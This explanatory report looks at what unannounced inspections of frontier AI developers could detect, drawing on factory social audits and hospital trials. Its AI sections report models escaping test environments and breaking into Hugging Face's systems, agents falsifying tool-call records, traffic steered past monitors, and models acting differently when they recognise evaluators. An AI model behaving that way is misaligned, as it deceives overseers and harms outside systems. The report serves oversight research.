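# What unannounced inspections of AI developers could realistically detect

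## What an unannounced inspection is and what access to AI developers exists now

In an unannounced inspection, outsiders with a right of access visit an organisation without telling it the date beforehand. Public authorities inspect restaurants, food and drug factories, and nuclear sites this way. Researchers now also discuss such inspections for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

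An inspector who arrived unannounced at an AI developer's office would learn little just by walking around. The office holds desks, laptops and people, while the computers that train and run the models are mostly in data centres elsewhere. Nearly everything of interest is in records, running software and the memories of staff. With a login and someone to explain the systems, an inspector might discover AI agents working without supervision, or an incident the company had not disclosed.

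### Kinds of visit

An announced inspection happens on a date both sides know in advance. The notice lets the company prepare rooms and computer accounts for the visitors. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a predictable schedule also gives a developer time to curate documents and influence how staff behave.

A semi-announced inspection takes place at some point within a stated window, such as a given month. Charnock and colleagues call their random spot checks unannounced, but the developer in their scheme knows the period in which the visit will come. A company that expects inspectors some time in March can behave well for the whole month.

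An event-triggered inspection follows an event such as a serious incident, a jump in a model's abilities or a change in what AI agents are allowed to do inside the company. It can come with or without warning. Most of these events are visible only to the developer, so the inspector usually depends on it to report them.

The value of surprise depends on concealment time, which is how long an organisation needs to hide or correct a practice so that a visitor would not find it. A developer could probably extend its monitoring to a neglected group of agents in an afternoon, so a week's notice would be ample to hide that gap. Retraining a large model takes longer than a week, so notice matters much less when an inspector comes to test the model itself. Any type of visit can be judged by its detection rate, which is the probability that the inspection finds a violation that is present.

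An audit is different from an inspection, though people often use the words interchangeably. An audit gathers evidence on whether a company meets a particular claim or standard, normally by appointment. An inspection examines what is happening in one place at one time, and an auditor may use one as a tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of an AI developer as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Much of the appeal of unannounced inspections is that they offer a simpler defence against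 deception until such thorough audits are possible.

In a model evaluation, the evaluator typically sends tasks to a pre-release version of the model over an API, a connection through which outside software can query the model, and scores the answers. The scores measure what the model can do, but not how many copies are running inside the company, what permissions they have, or whether anyone reads the alarms. An embedded assessment comes closer to covering these, because outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. However, the developer has agreed to the assessment and knows that the outsiders are there.

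### What there is to inspect

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A training run is one continuous process of computing those numbers, either from data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in its training. Charnock and colleagues report that a model can show signs of scheming (following instructions on the surface while covertly pursuing another aim) midway through a run and no visible trace of it at the end, so checkpoints are worth an inspector's attention.

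Developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect a growing number of the most capable systems to remain internal, possibly for as long as they are in use. Someone who tests only released products would miss these systems.

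AI agents do much of the internal work. An agent is a model that receives a goal and a set of tools and then acts on its own over many steps, such as writing code, running experiments, or starting other agents ("subagents") to handle parts of the job. Some agents may be able to access the company's production code and model weights, or launch training runs. Developers confine some agents to a sandbox, a computing environment that, as far as the developer knows, has no access to other systems. Each session leaves a transcript, the stored record of the agent's instructions, writing and actions.

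Monitoring is the automated and human review of what these agents do. A monitor, often an AI model, flags suspicious transcripts. Strong monitors are expensive to run, so developers often use cheap ones for most of the traffic and keep the strong ones for work they class as high-risk. Filters then discard some of the flags, and a person reads some of the rest, often after the agent has finished the job. An inspector can ask what gets through at each of these points.

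### Practices an inspector might look for

Unmonitored internal agents are the best-documented problem. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it found that the system missed calls to subagents entirely. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored. Yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on a set of cybersecurity tests, and in July 2026 models escaped from those tests and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a very small unmonitored share is a serious gap if it includes tests like these. Agents with more access than their tasks require are a related problem, as are agents that run outside a sandbox without good reason. Anthropic has said that only some of its internal agents run in a sandbox.

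Skipped or rushed tests are harder to establish, because a skipped test leaves no results. The inspector has to work from dates and gaps in the records, such as an approval that precedes the evaluation it should rest on. Companies sometimes disclose these omissions themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally updates its monitoring system's filters without evaluating how many real problems the new filters would let through.

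An undeclared training run becomes a violation once a developer has promised, or is legally required, to disclose or limit its training. This could soon matter in practice. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to make the slowdown verifiable. The obvious way to cheat would be to leave a training run undeclared. METR has also found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their computing use, so some might struggle to list all their runs even in good faith.

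Companies may also fail to report incidents. In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. It did so because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An inspector could compare a company's incident log with what reached the government, but this would catch only incidents that somebody noticed. Some of the break-ins that Anthropic's models committed during its own testing went undetected at first.

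### The comparison with factories

There is little experience of inspecting AI companies, so the most useful evidence on surprise inspections comes from elsewhere, above all from social audits. In a social audit, auditors, usually from a private firm, check a factory's working conditions against a code of conduct by touring the site, reading the payroll and time records, and interviewing workers. Clothing and electronics brands have commissioned these audits for decades, which has given factories time to learn how to pass them. Some practise staged compliance, arranging conditions for the inspection that do not hold on ordinary days. Some coach staff, telling them beforehand what to say to an inspector. Others keep double books, with one set of records for the inspectors and another that shows what happened.

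This closely resembles the situation at an AI company in the ways that matter for concealment. In both cases, a private business has made promises to outsiders, holds the records that would show whether it keeps those promises, and has employees with reasons not to embarrass it. But the comparison has two limits.

One difference is that the evidence at an AI company is mostly digital. An inspector can see a blocked fire exit by walking past it, but can find an unmonitored agent only by querying the right system. There is also far more evidence to review. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to go through, and the AI-assisted analysis alone cost roughly $400,000. The records were also unreliable. The agents had learned to falsify their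 tool calls, so that the commands and outputs in a transcript no longer matched what the agent had done, and the investigators found such techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. When a factory keeps false records, someone in management has written them, but here the agents had corrupted the records themselves, possibly without any manager knowing.

The other limit is that a developer may not know about faults in its model or the systems built around it. A manager who locks a fire door knows that it is locked, but Anthropic did not know that changing a single software setting could disguise its agents' traffic and steer it past the monitors. METR found the flaw during its March visit and called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure. A developer's own tests can also miss problems in a model. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations,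 which look for harmful tendencies, failed to detect severe misalignment in a model known as Hacker-Opus, although the model showed a strong propensity to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Surprise only helps against concealment, so a company that is unaware of a fault can answer every question truthfully and still be running a dangerous model.

Surprising the staff also does not guarantee that the model behaves as usual. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to spot in newer models, whose written reasoning no longer reveals that they have recognised the person. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician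 who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced by random sampling because it does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Transcripts of ordinary past work may therefore give an inspector better evidence than questions put to the model during the visit.

### Access in December 2026

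On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House's later statement lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checking:

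- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that verifies that those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

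It also had no dates until the companies agreed some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Writing on 6 December, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

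The January date may be the more important of the two for anyone designing an inspection. An inspector needs a standard to compare a company's practices with, and in September none existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Minimum standards would provide one, though the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. Neither the four layers nor the December timetable includes a right to arrive unannounced.

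Some outside scrutiny also comes from laws and regulatory codes. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and California's SB 53, under which developers send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluation of their models. These audits, reports and tests are distinct from a legal power to enter premises.

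Outside evaluators have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement during 2026. Critics of OpenAI's new programme told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' scopes are narrow and their access to staff is limited. The US Federal Trade Commission has also opened a broad investigation into safety practices at the two companies, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) reported on 1 October, citing the Washington Post. The agency had not disclosed the investigation's scope, but such investigations normally proceed through demands for documents and testimony. As of 6 December 2026, no unannounced safety inspection of a frontier developer was publicly known.

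## How factories hide violations from auditors

Most of what outsiders know about audit deception comes from factory workers who described it to researchers away from work. Auditors catch some of it themselves, but successful deceptions don't appear in audit reports, so they can't be counted from those reports.

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) is the fullest collection of such accounts. The non-profit, which investigates abuses in supply chains, had interviewed hundreds of garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar since 2016, in the workers' own languages and without their employers' knowledge. At most of the nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills it investigated, workers described at least one way employers or recruiters deceived auditors. These findings cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry, because the interviewers did not ask everyone about audits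 and the subject often came up incidentally. Three Indian manufacturing groups, a factory in Myanmar and a factory in Malaysia denied the findings.

*Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2007) examines nine suppliers in the Chinese province of Guangdong that three Swedish toy retailers considered among their best. In spring 2004, two former factory workers interviewed 108 of the suppliers' employees outside the factory gates at mealtimes. All nine suppliers were breaking the retailers' codes of conduct, although buyers audited them several times a year. Seven deceived the auditors by telling workers what to say. Of these, four also hid part of the workforce, three forged pay lists, three forged time cards, three paid workers for "correct" answers, and one handed out forged contracts. The interviewers belonged to a labour-rights group with a political agenda, which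 could have biased the results, but workers from different departments of the same factory gave nearly the same answers.

Auditors give similar accounts. In Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), one auditor with long experience in Asia compared the job to Tom and Jerry. For the report, researchers interviewed 20 current or former auditors and 23 people from clothing suppliers and brands, most of whom would speak only anonymously. They also spoke to garment workers and analysed 50 audit reports.

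### Staged conditions

Appearance is the easiest thing for a factory to fake. A worker in Myanmar told Transparentem that her factory made her wear a mask against down feathers only when auditors were due. Another said that the clinic had medicine and the bathrooms had soap only during visits. An auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that factories clear blocked exits and unlock certain doors for the audit. These changes should take no more than a few hours, and the factory can undo them once the auditors have left. Surprise inspections ought to help most here, because any visitor would notice these hazards on an ordinary day.

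Some staging, however, relies on props that stay in place between audits. At one Malaysian factory, migrant workers had keys to the lockers that held their passports. Several said the keys were useless because the lockers were in a guarded room that they needed supervisors' signatures to enter. One worker said that on audit days, staff put on a show of workers fetching and returning their passports. An auditor who arrived without warning would have missed the show but would still have seen the lockers and keys. The manufacturer said workers could get their passports at any time, and an assessor hired by one of its buyers found no deception. Several workers Transparentem interviewed after that assessment still said otherwise.

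In 2018, the Guardian reported a similar scheme at Top Glove, the world's largest maker of rubber gloves. The company denied withholding passports, but workers said they received the keys to their passport lockers only temporarily. Auditors had conducted 28 social audits in two years without resolving the problem. An auditor could have tested the arrangement by picking a worker at random and asking to see their passport immediately.

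### Coached workers

Factories coach workers to hide what an auditor can learn only by asking them, such as their real age, unpaid overtime, or a fee paid to a recruiter. Managers can arrange this quickly. Two workers at a Malaysian factory said that managers held a meeting the day before an audit and told staff to say the company had already repaid their recruitment fees. The company had not yet done so, though it did later. A factory in Myanmar handed out written answers, then hid the sheets before the auditors came. A few workers at other factories in Myanmar reported being paid 10,000 to 30,000 kyat for good answers, two to six times the daily minimum wage.

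Workers can also be coached to give false answers long before anyone schedules a visit. An Indian worker hired at 15 had to memorise a false date of birth and give it to anyone who asked. Recruiters in Bangladesh filmed migrants saying that they had paid no fees, and threatened to cancel the flights of those who refused. One man had paid about $1,650. The owner of the two Malaysian factories where the migrants were going to work had asked for such videos as evidence that recruiters were not charging them. The recruiters used this safeguard to hide the fees, quite possibly without the owner's knowledge.

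In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors that Transparentem cites, 40% had met workers who seemed coached. Signs of coaching include identical answers and answers that don't hold up under indirect questioning. Hla Tun, an auditor who works in Thailand and Myanmar, told Human Rights Watch that when workers deny doing overtime, he asks whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. Transparentem suggests asking young workers how long ago they left school or how old their siblings are, since a worker who claims to be 18 may say that an older sister is 17.

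Most audits allow little time for these questions. After one Transparentem investigation, two audits of the same site, which had between 1,500 and 2,000 workers, gave contradictory results. One company's team interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problems needing immediate action. A consultancy working for other companies interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days and found several. The second team also interviewed more people, so time may not explain all of the difference, but coached answers are more likely to go undetected in a rushed visit. Interviews away from the workplace make coaching harder, but they are rare.

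Coaching workers for audits occasionally works against the factory. *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2014) relays the account of a toy factory owner in Guangdong who found that coaching taught workers their rights, and that they then asked for better conditions.

### False records

Factories usually forge records of pay and working hours. Nike said in its own corporate responsibility report that falsified information on wages and hours was "common" in Chinese factories (Financial Times, 2005). The Fair Labor Association, which audits suppliers for brands, found fake wage records at 40% of the suppliers it audited in 2010, according to Transparentem. Electronics factories falsify records too. The Wire China's *Crisis of Confidence* (2022) recounts reports of falsified records, excessive overtime and crowded dormitories at plants in Chengdu and Shenzhen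 run by Apple's supplier Foxconn. Apple then had outside auditors, including the non-profit Verité, evaluate its supply chain.

Some of the toy suppliers in Guangdong kept double books. Every payday they had workers sign both a correct and an incorrect pay list, and they kept the incorrect one for inspections. Because the false list was always ready, an auditor who arrived unannounced and asked for the payroll would get the same document as one who had made an appointment.

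Advance notice also gives factories time to forge records. BusinessWeek's *Secrets, Lies, and Sweatshops* (2006) describes Ningbo Beifa, a Chinese pen maker that learned in late 2005 that Wal-Mart's auditors were coming. A consultant advised it on creating authentic-looking records, coached managers on likely questions, and suggested keeping workers with grievances off the premises on the day of the audit. An administrator at the factory said that it followed much of this advice and passed without changing any of its practices. If the audit had been unannounced, the factory would have had to keep forged records ready at all times or do without them.

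Workers exposed false payroll records at V.K. Garment, a Thai factory that made clothes for the supermarket chain Tesco. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Canning, 2025) reconstructs the case from audit reports, court documents and press investigations. Auditors from the firm Intertek made semi-announced visits in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and recorded no significant violations. Workers later said that managers had produced fake payroll records and forced them to sign. In July 2020 some of them showed the auditors their real payslips. Two recorded pay 54% and 45% below the figures in the company's books. The factory's managers denied ever seeing such a payslip, but senior management in Bangkok, reached by phone, acknowledged the issue.

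Auditors sent by buyers after a Transparentem investigation found a second set of books at an Indian manufacturer, which had used it to hide workers' true hours from earlier auditors. The manufacturer said the duplicate was a safeguard against faults in its attendance system. An AI developer could offer a similar explanation more plausibly, since engineers routinely log the same event in several places. Because duplicate records alone would not prove concealment, an inspector would need to ask which copy the company uses to run its business.

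The hardest case is a genuine record that leaves out the violation. Two workers at another Malaysian factory said that it used to deduct their debts to recruiters from their wages and list the deduction on their payslips. After an audit, they said, the line disappeared and workers paid the recruiters directly. The factory denied making the deductions. If the workers were right, an auditor could check every payslip against the bank transfers and find them accurate.

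Outsiders may also falsify records before a factory receives them. In India, a training centre or other third party sometimes altered the birth dates on teenagers' identity documents, so the factory's copy matched a false original. Transparentem found the problem by comparing documents from different sources. Some birth dates in employees' insurance records were one to six years earlier than those on school certificates or genuine identity cards. The method works because management does not control the school's records. A cloud provider's invoices could provide the same kind of check at an AI company.

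The most extensive figures on unreliable evidence come from Cornell University researchers, who examined 40,458 audits over seven years and judged about 45% to rest on falsified or unreliable information, according to *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* in The Conversation. *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* in the Toronto Star gives a somewhat lower figure, 41%, from a later book by Sarosh Kuruvilla, one of the researchers. Neither figure can include forgeries that no one detected. The unreliable audits also showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so a very good result could mean either that a factory treats its workers well or that it prepared well for the audit.

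### Hidden workers

Factories hide people whose presence is a violation, especially children and teenagers working illegal hours. At almost every site Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid young staff or told them to stay away during audits. The hidden workers waited in dormitories, bathrooms, a pump room, a warehouse and a cellar. Hiding lasted from ten minutes to eight hours in India. At one Indian mill, managers locked workers under 18 in a room until the auditors left. In Guangdong, some toy factory workers spent the audit at the local cinema. Suppliers also had workers pack up and hide their belongings to make the workforce look smaller.

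Factories can hide many violations with hardly any warning. "The audit[or] comes from the front; we go home from the back," said a worker in Myanmar. A factory that has chosen a hiding place and told everyone where to go can empty a room while the visitor signs in. Other methods require notice, such as telling day labourers not to come in that week. At least one factory in Myanmar seems to have used a permanent arrangement. A young worker there had to work nights because, according to her manager, auditors came during the day. Even a surprise visit would have missed her unless it took place at night. Transparentem therefore recommends unannounced audits at night and on weekends.

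Auditors who find no violations can't easily tell why. In response to Transparentem's findings, buyers commissioned audits of all the factories it had investigated in Myanmar. The auditors found no current workers under 18, but one company said that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. The factories may have stopped using underage workers by then, or hidden them again.

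Some inspectors have responded by watching factories from outside. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sweatshop snoops take on China factories* mentions a team that rented a hotel room overlooking a factory's entrance. It also mentions a plan for a free telephone line for anonymous worker complaints. A larger budget also helps. One expert told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, covered several factories and dormitories, and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

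An AI developer could stop a group of agents faster than a factory can empty a room. But the agents would leave transcripts, and unless someone deleted those, an inspector would have a better chance of discovering afterwards that the agents had been running.

### Undeclared sites

Factories can hide a whole workplace, along with its hours, wages and hazards, by moving work elsewhere. Supply and Demand Chain Executive's *Do Supply Chain Audits Work?* describes a BBC investigation that found suppliers in the Turkish clothing industry outsourcing work without authorisation, out of auditors' view. Setting up a subcontractor probably takes weeks, and the arrangement then continues whether or not auditors are visiting.

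The second site can be a worker's home. Egels-Zandén returned to four of the nine toy suppliers in 2009. One had stopped coaching workers and hiding staff, but now let workers take work home at night for a fixed rate per piece. An auditor who visited after closing time would have found the factory empty. Egels-Zandén learned of the practice from workers.

Transparentem also cites cases in which consultants in India or China took auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they meant to inspect. This works only if someone else arranges the trip, so auditors can prevent it by going to the right address on their own. But an unannounced visit to a declared site won't reveal an undeclared one. To detect one, an auditor could compare the goods a factory ships with what its workers and machines could have made, but a standard audit leaves little time for this. Inspectors at an AI company would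 have the same difficulty detecting an undeclared training run on rented computers.

### Why honesty costs orders

A factory that fails an audit may lose its customers. Fixing the problem can cost more than hiding it, especially if the remedy is higher wages or slower production. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) analysed this choice in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* and found that auditing can push a supplier to hide violations instead of fixing them.

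Workers also have reasons to hide violations. One in Myanmar told Transparentem that workers lie because the factory would lose its orders if it failed an audit. The employees in Guangdong said they lied because managers would punish them for honest answers and retailers might stop buying if they learned the truth. The auditors who inspected V.K. Garment in July 2020 promised confidentiality to the workers they interviewed, but managers summoned staff after the audit and demanded to know who had talked. The following month, the company asked workers to reapply for their jobs and locked out the 134 who refused.

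An audit costs little compared with what a factory stands to lose. Human Rights Watch cites a study of a large supplier to 70 brands, in which audits cost between $645 and $3,700 each. For that money, auditors typically get a day or two to cover everything from wages to fire safety. The factory can spend weeks preparing, and consultancies in China, Bangladesh, India, Malaysia and elsewhere will help. Some of this help is legitimate, but an auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that in most cases the consultants help factories cheat by manipulating records and coaching staff.

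Buyers sometimes make honest compliance nearly impossible. Managers at the toy suppliers said that customers changed delivery dates and order sizes, then fined them for late delivery, while also requiring them to limit overtime. By the 2009 visits, the four suppliers had improved a great deal since 2004. They met six of the eight standards that Egels-Zandén checked, and only one still coached workers and paid them for correct answers, down from three. The buyers' conflicting demands may explain why all four nevertheless exceeded the limit on working hours in the peak season, and why one that had used no deception in 2004 was now forging time cards to hide overtime.

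Part of the improvement seems to have come from buyers, who in many cases had begun to punish deception more severely than the violations themselves. A labour shortage and a stricter labour law also improved conditions, and four factories are too few to separate these causes. The change in penalties is still worth copying, because an AI developer that expects to lose a product launch whenever it admits to an unmonitored agent has the same reason to hide the agent as a factory has to hide child labour.

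### Audited factories that later failed

In September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Pakistan, trapped and killed more than 250 people. The Italian firm RINA had certified the factory only weeks earlier under SA8000, a labour standard that includes workplace safety. Social audits cover fire exits, which is why factories unlock doors for the day of the audit. The disaster does not prove that anyone deceived the auditors, who could have missed the danger through carelessness.

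The 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, was a different kind of failure. The eight-storey building was structurally unsound. Human Rights Watch notes that auditors had also conducted social audits there, but judging whether a building can bear its load is a structural engineer's job. Social auditors could have done their job honestly, even on a surprise visit, without learning that the building was about to fall. The mistake was to treat an approval of working conditions as an assurance that the building was safe. Likewise, an inspector who checks an AI developer's monitoring could not vouch for the model's safety.

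### The auditing industry's reply

Audit firms accept much of this criticism, but argue that people expect too much of a short visit. ELEVATE, a large audit firm, said in 2019 that social audits "are not designed to capture" violations such as forced labour and harassment. In a survey it ran in Bangladesh, 30% of workers said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment, while its audits there reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, at a rate of 0.18%. The survey counted workers and the audits counted findings, so the two figures don't give a detection rate, but this difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Impactt, another audit firm, said that standard audits interview too few people to uncover recruitment fees.

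Auditors also blame their clients for weak audits. One told Human Rights Watch that a buyer who sends one person for a day gets "one-person-for-a-day level of results". Audit firms that offer three-day visits lose business to firms that offer one-day visits. Auditors can recommend changes but can't make a brand pay for them. Their complaint about cost is fair, but firms that know the limits of a one-day visit still sell the certificate. According to Supply Chain Digest, a director of a British audit firm said that most audits try to prove that a problem is absent rather than to find things out.

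Secrecy makes audit results harder to correct. Workers are best placed to spot false entries in the reports on their own factories, but they usually have no right to see those reports, according to Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits, Not People* (2020).

The US government has become stricter about which audits it accepts. *Can Social Audits Work in China?*, published by The Outlaw Ocean, reports that in November 2023 the customs agency advised that an audit can help to clear a company of forced labour only if it was unannounced, covered every indicator of forced labour and included interviews in the workers' native languages. Even an unannounced audit can miss forced labour if the auditors don't check for every sign of it or can't speak with the workers. The same article describes a Chinese clothing factory that employed North Koreans. Its defenders produced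 two audits, but a judge rejected them because the auditors had probably not checked anyone's nationality and did not speak Korean.

### Which deceptions depend on notice

A factory that doesn't know the date of an audit cannot rehearse the day before, tell casual workers to stay away that week, or hire a consultant to forge records in time. But if the auditor spends twenty minutes at reception, the factory can still hand out masks and send teenage workers out of the back door. Unannounced audits are therefore much less effective when the factory can delay the auditor between the gate and the workshop.

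Other deceptions are in place every day, including second payrolls, altered identity cards, debts that workers repay outside the payroll, and workshops that appear on no list. The toy retailer Top Toy had included unannounced visits in its monitoring since 1999, yet in 2004 at least four of its six suppliers in Egels-Zandén's study were deceiving auditors. An unannounced inspector at such a factory will find the same false records as one who called ahead. To expose them, the inspector needs evidence that management does not control, such as the payslips that workers at V.K. Garment had kept.

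## When surprise visits find more than announced ones

A factory that knows the date of an audit can unlock its fire exits and coach its workers, so auditors who arrive without warning should find more violations. Researchers have rarely measured how many more. In the largest study of factories, surprise made almost no difference to the average number of violations, and in a randomised trial in Danish hospitals it made no detectable difference. But when American drug inspectors began arriving unannounced at Indian plants, they walked in on staff forging records. These results are compatible because surprise visits prevent only some kinds of concealment, and they matter only where people have a reason to hide something.

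### Social audits

The best figures come from one of the world's largest social auditing firms, which opened its records to researchers on condition of anonymity. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed 16,795 audits the firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. On each visit, the auditors completed a yes-or-no checklist on matters such as locked exits, first-aid supplies, child labour and the minimum wage. They marked an average of 6.5 items per audit as violations.

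Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare each factory with itself. This kept the result from being distorted if worse factories happened to get more surprise visits. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors, who paid, and whether the visit was a follow-up. Unannounced audits found about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, which came with several weeks' notice. That is an increase of roughly 3%, and it may be due to chance, since a gap this large would appear about 15% of the time even if notice made no difference. Who paid for the audit mattered more. Auditors recorded 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did.

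An average like this could hide a real benefit of surprise, because the count gives a missing first-aid kit the same weight as child labor. Unannounced audits could expose the worst abuses at a few factories and barely change the average. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) also reports, from interviews with auditors and brand managers, that factories sometimes refuse entry to unannounced auditors. A refused audit presumably adds no violations to the database, although the refusal may be more informative than any violation an audit would have recorded.

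The 0.2 figure may also be too high. The buyer usually decided whether to announce an audit. If buyers tended to skip the notice when they had just heard a complaint, some of the extra violations reflect the complaint rather than the surprise.

Later work by the same researchers treats the matter as more settled. Hugill and colleagues say the earlier study demonstrated that auditors find fewer violations when they announce their visits. Short and Toffel, in *Manage the Suppliers That Could Harm Your Brand*, list surprise among the features of the most accurate audits. Surprise visits are sensible given what workers say about audit days, but the estimate of 0.2 doesn't establish that they find more violations.

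The auditing firm's records classify every visit as either announced or unannounced, so they cannot show whether a semi-announced audit, with a window of some weeks, works more like a surprise or an appointment. Brands could help answer this from their own files, but they publish very little. KnowTheChain, which rates companies on how they deal with forced labour, found that 15 of 38 companies said they conducted, or might conduct, unannounced audits of suppliers, but none disclosed what share of its audits were unannounced.

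### Hospitals

The cleanest test comes from Denmark, where researchers randomly chose which hospitals to surprise. For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals. Each hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the inspectors, so it assumed the inspection would take place in the two days before. The inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12.

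The inspectors worked in pairs, a doctor and a nurse, and rated the departments they visited against 113 indicators of good practice. Across 16,202 ratings, the hospitals that knew the date fell short on 3.5% of theirs and the surprised hospitals on 4.0%. In the main statistical analysis, the surprised hospitals fell short 0.6 percentage points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 points less often to 2.5 points more often). A separate analysis of the standards most critical to patient safety also found no significant difference.

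The researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of five percentage points, and the result rules out a gap that large, but not a smaller one that could still matter. On a base of 3.5%, an extra 2.5 points would mean that surprise inspectors found about 70% more problems. The 16,202 ratings also provide less information than their number suggests, because ratings from the same hospital were far more alike than the researchers had planned for.

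A bigger limitation is that managers who knew the inspection date had no formal incentive to prepare. The researchers had agreed to keep the results from the public, and no hospital's accreditation depended on them. Danish doctors were also already complaining about the time that accreditation took from patients. Ehlers and colleagues considered whether managers had deliberately chosen not to prepare, but could not verify it. If so, the trial compared unannounced visits with announced visits that nobody had prepared for.

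Advance notice would probably also make little difference in a pilot inspection of an AI developer if the results were confidential and had no consequences. That finding would not carry over to an inspection that could delay a product launch.

Ehlers and colleagues mention one earlier study that suggested the opposite, a pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes. It indicated that more organisations would miss the accreditation threshold in short-notice inspections than had missed it in the previous round. But a comparison between rounds is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since other things can change in the meantime.

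The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits American health care facilities, moved towards unannounced visits in 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in other weeks. According to Healthcare Dive, the data covered 1.7 million Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of those admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% in other weeks. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%.

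The hospitals did not know the date, so they could hardly have arranged to admit healthier patients that week, and the number of admissions did not change significantly. Staff probably worked more carefully while being watched. Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says* explains that this could happen because many hospitals quickly alert their staff to an inspection and hold training sessions to improve performance. More than 98% of the facilities passed.

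This study included no announced visits, so it cannot show that surprise visits detect more. It does suggest that surprise wears off quickly. An inspector who judges a hospital only by what happens after the alert goes out will see better care than patients received the week before. Engineers at an AI company might likewise read their monitoring alarms more attentively while an inspector is on site, so there is reason to look first at how they handled the previous week's alarms.

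### Drug factories

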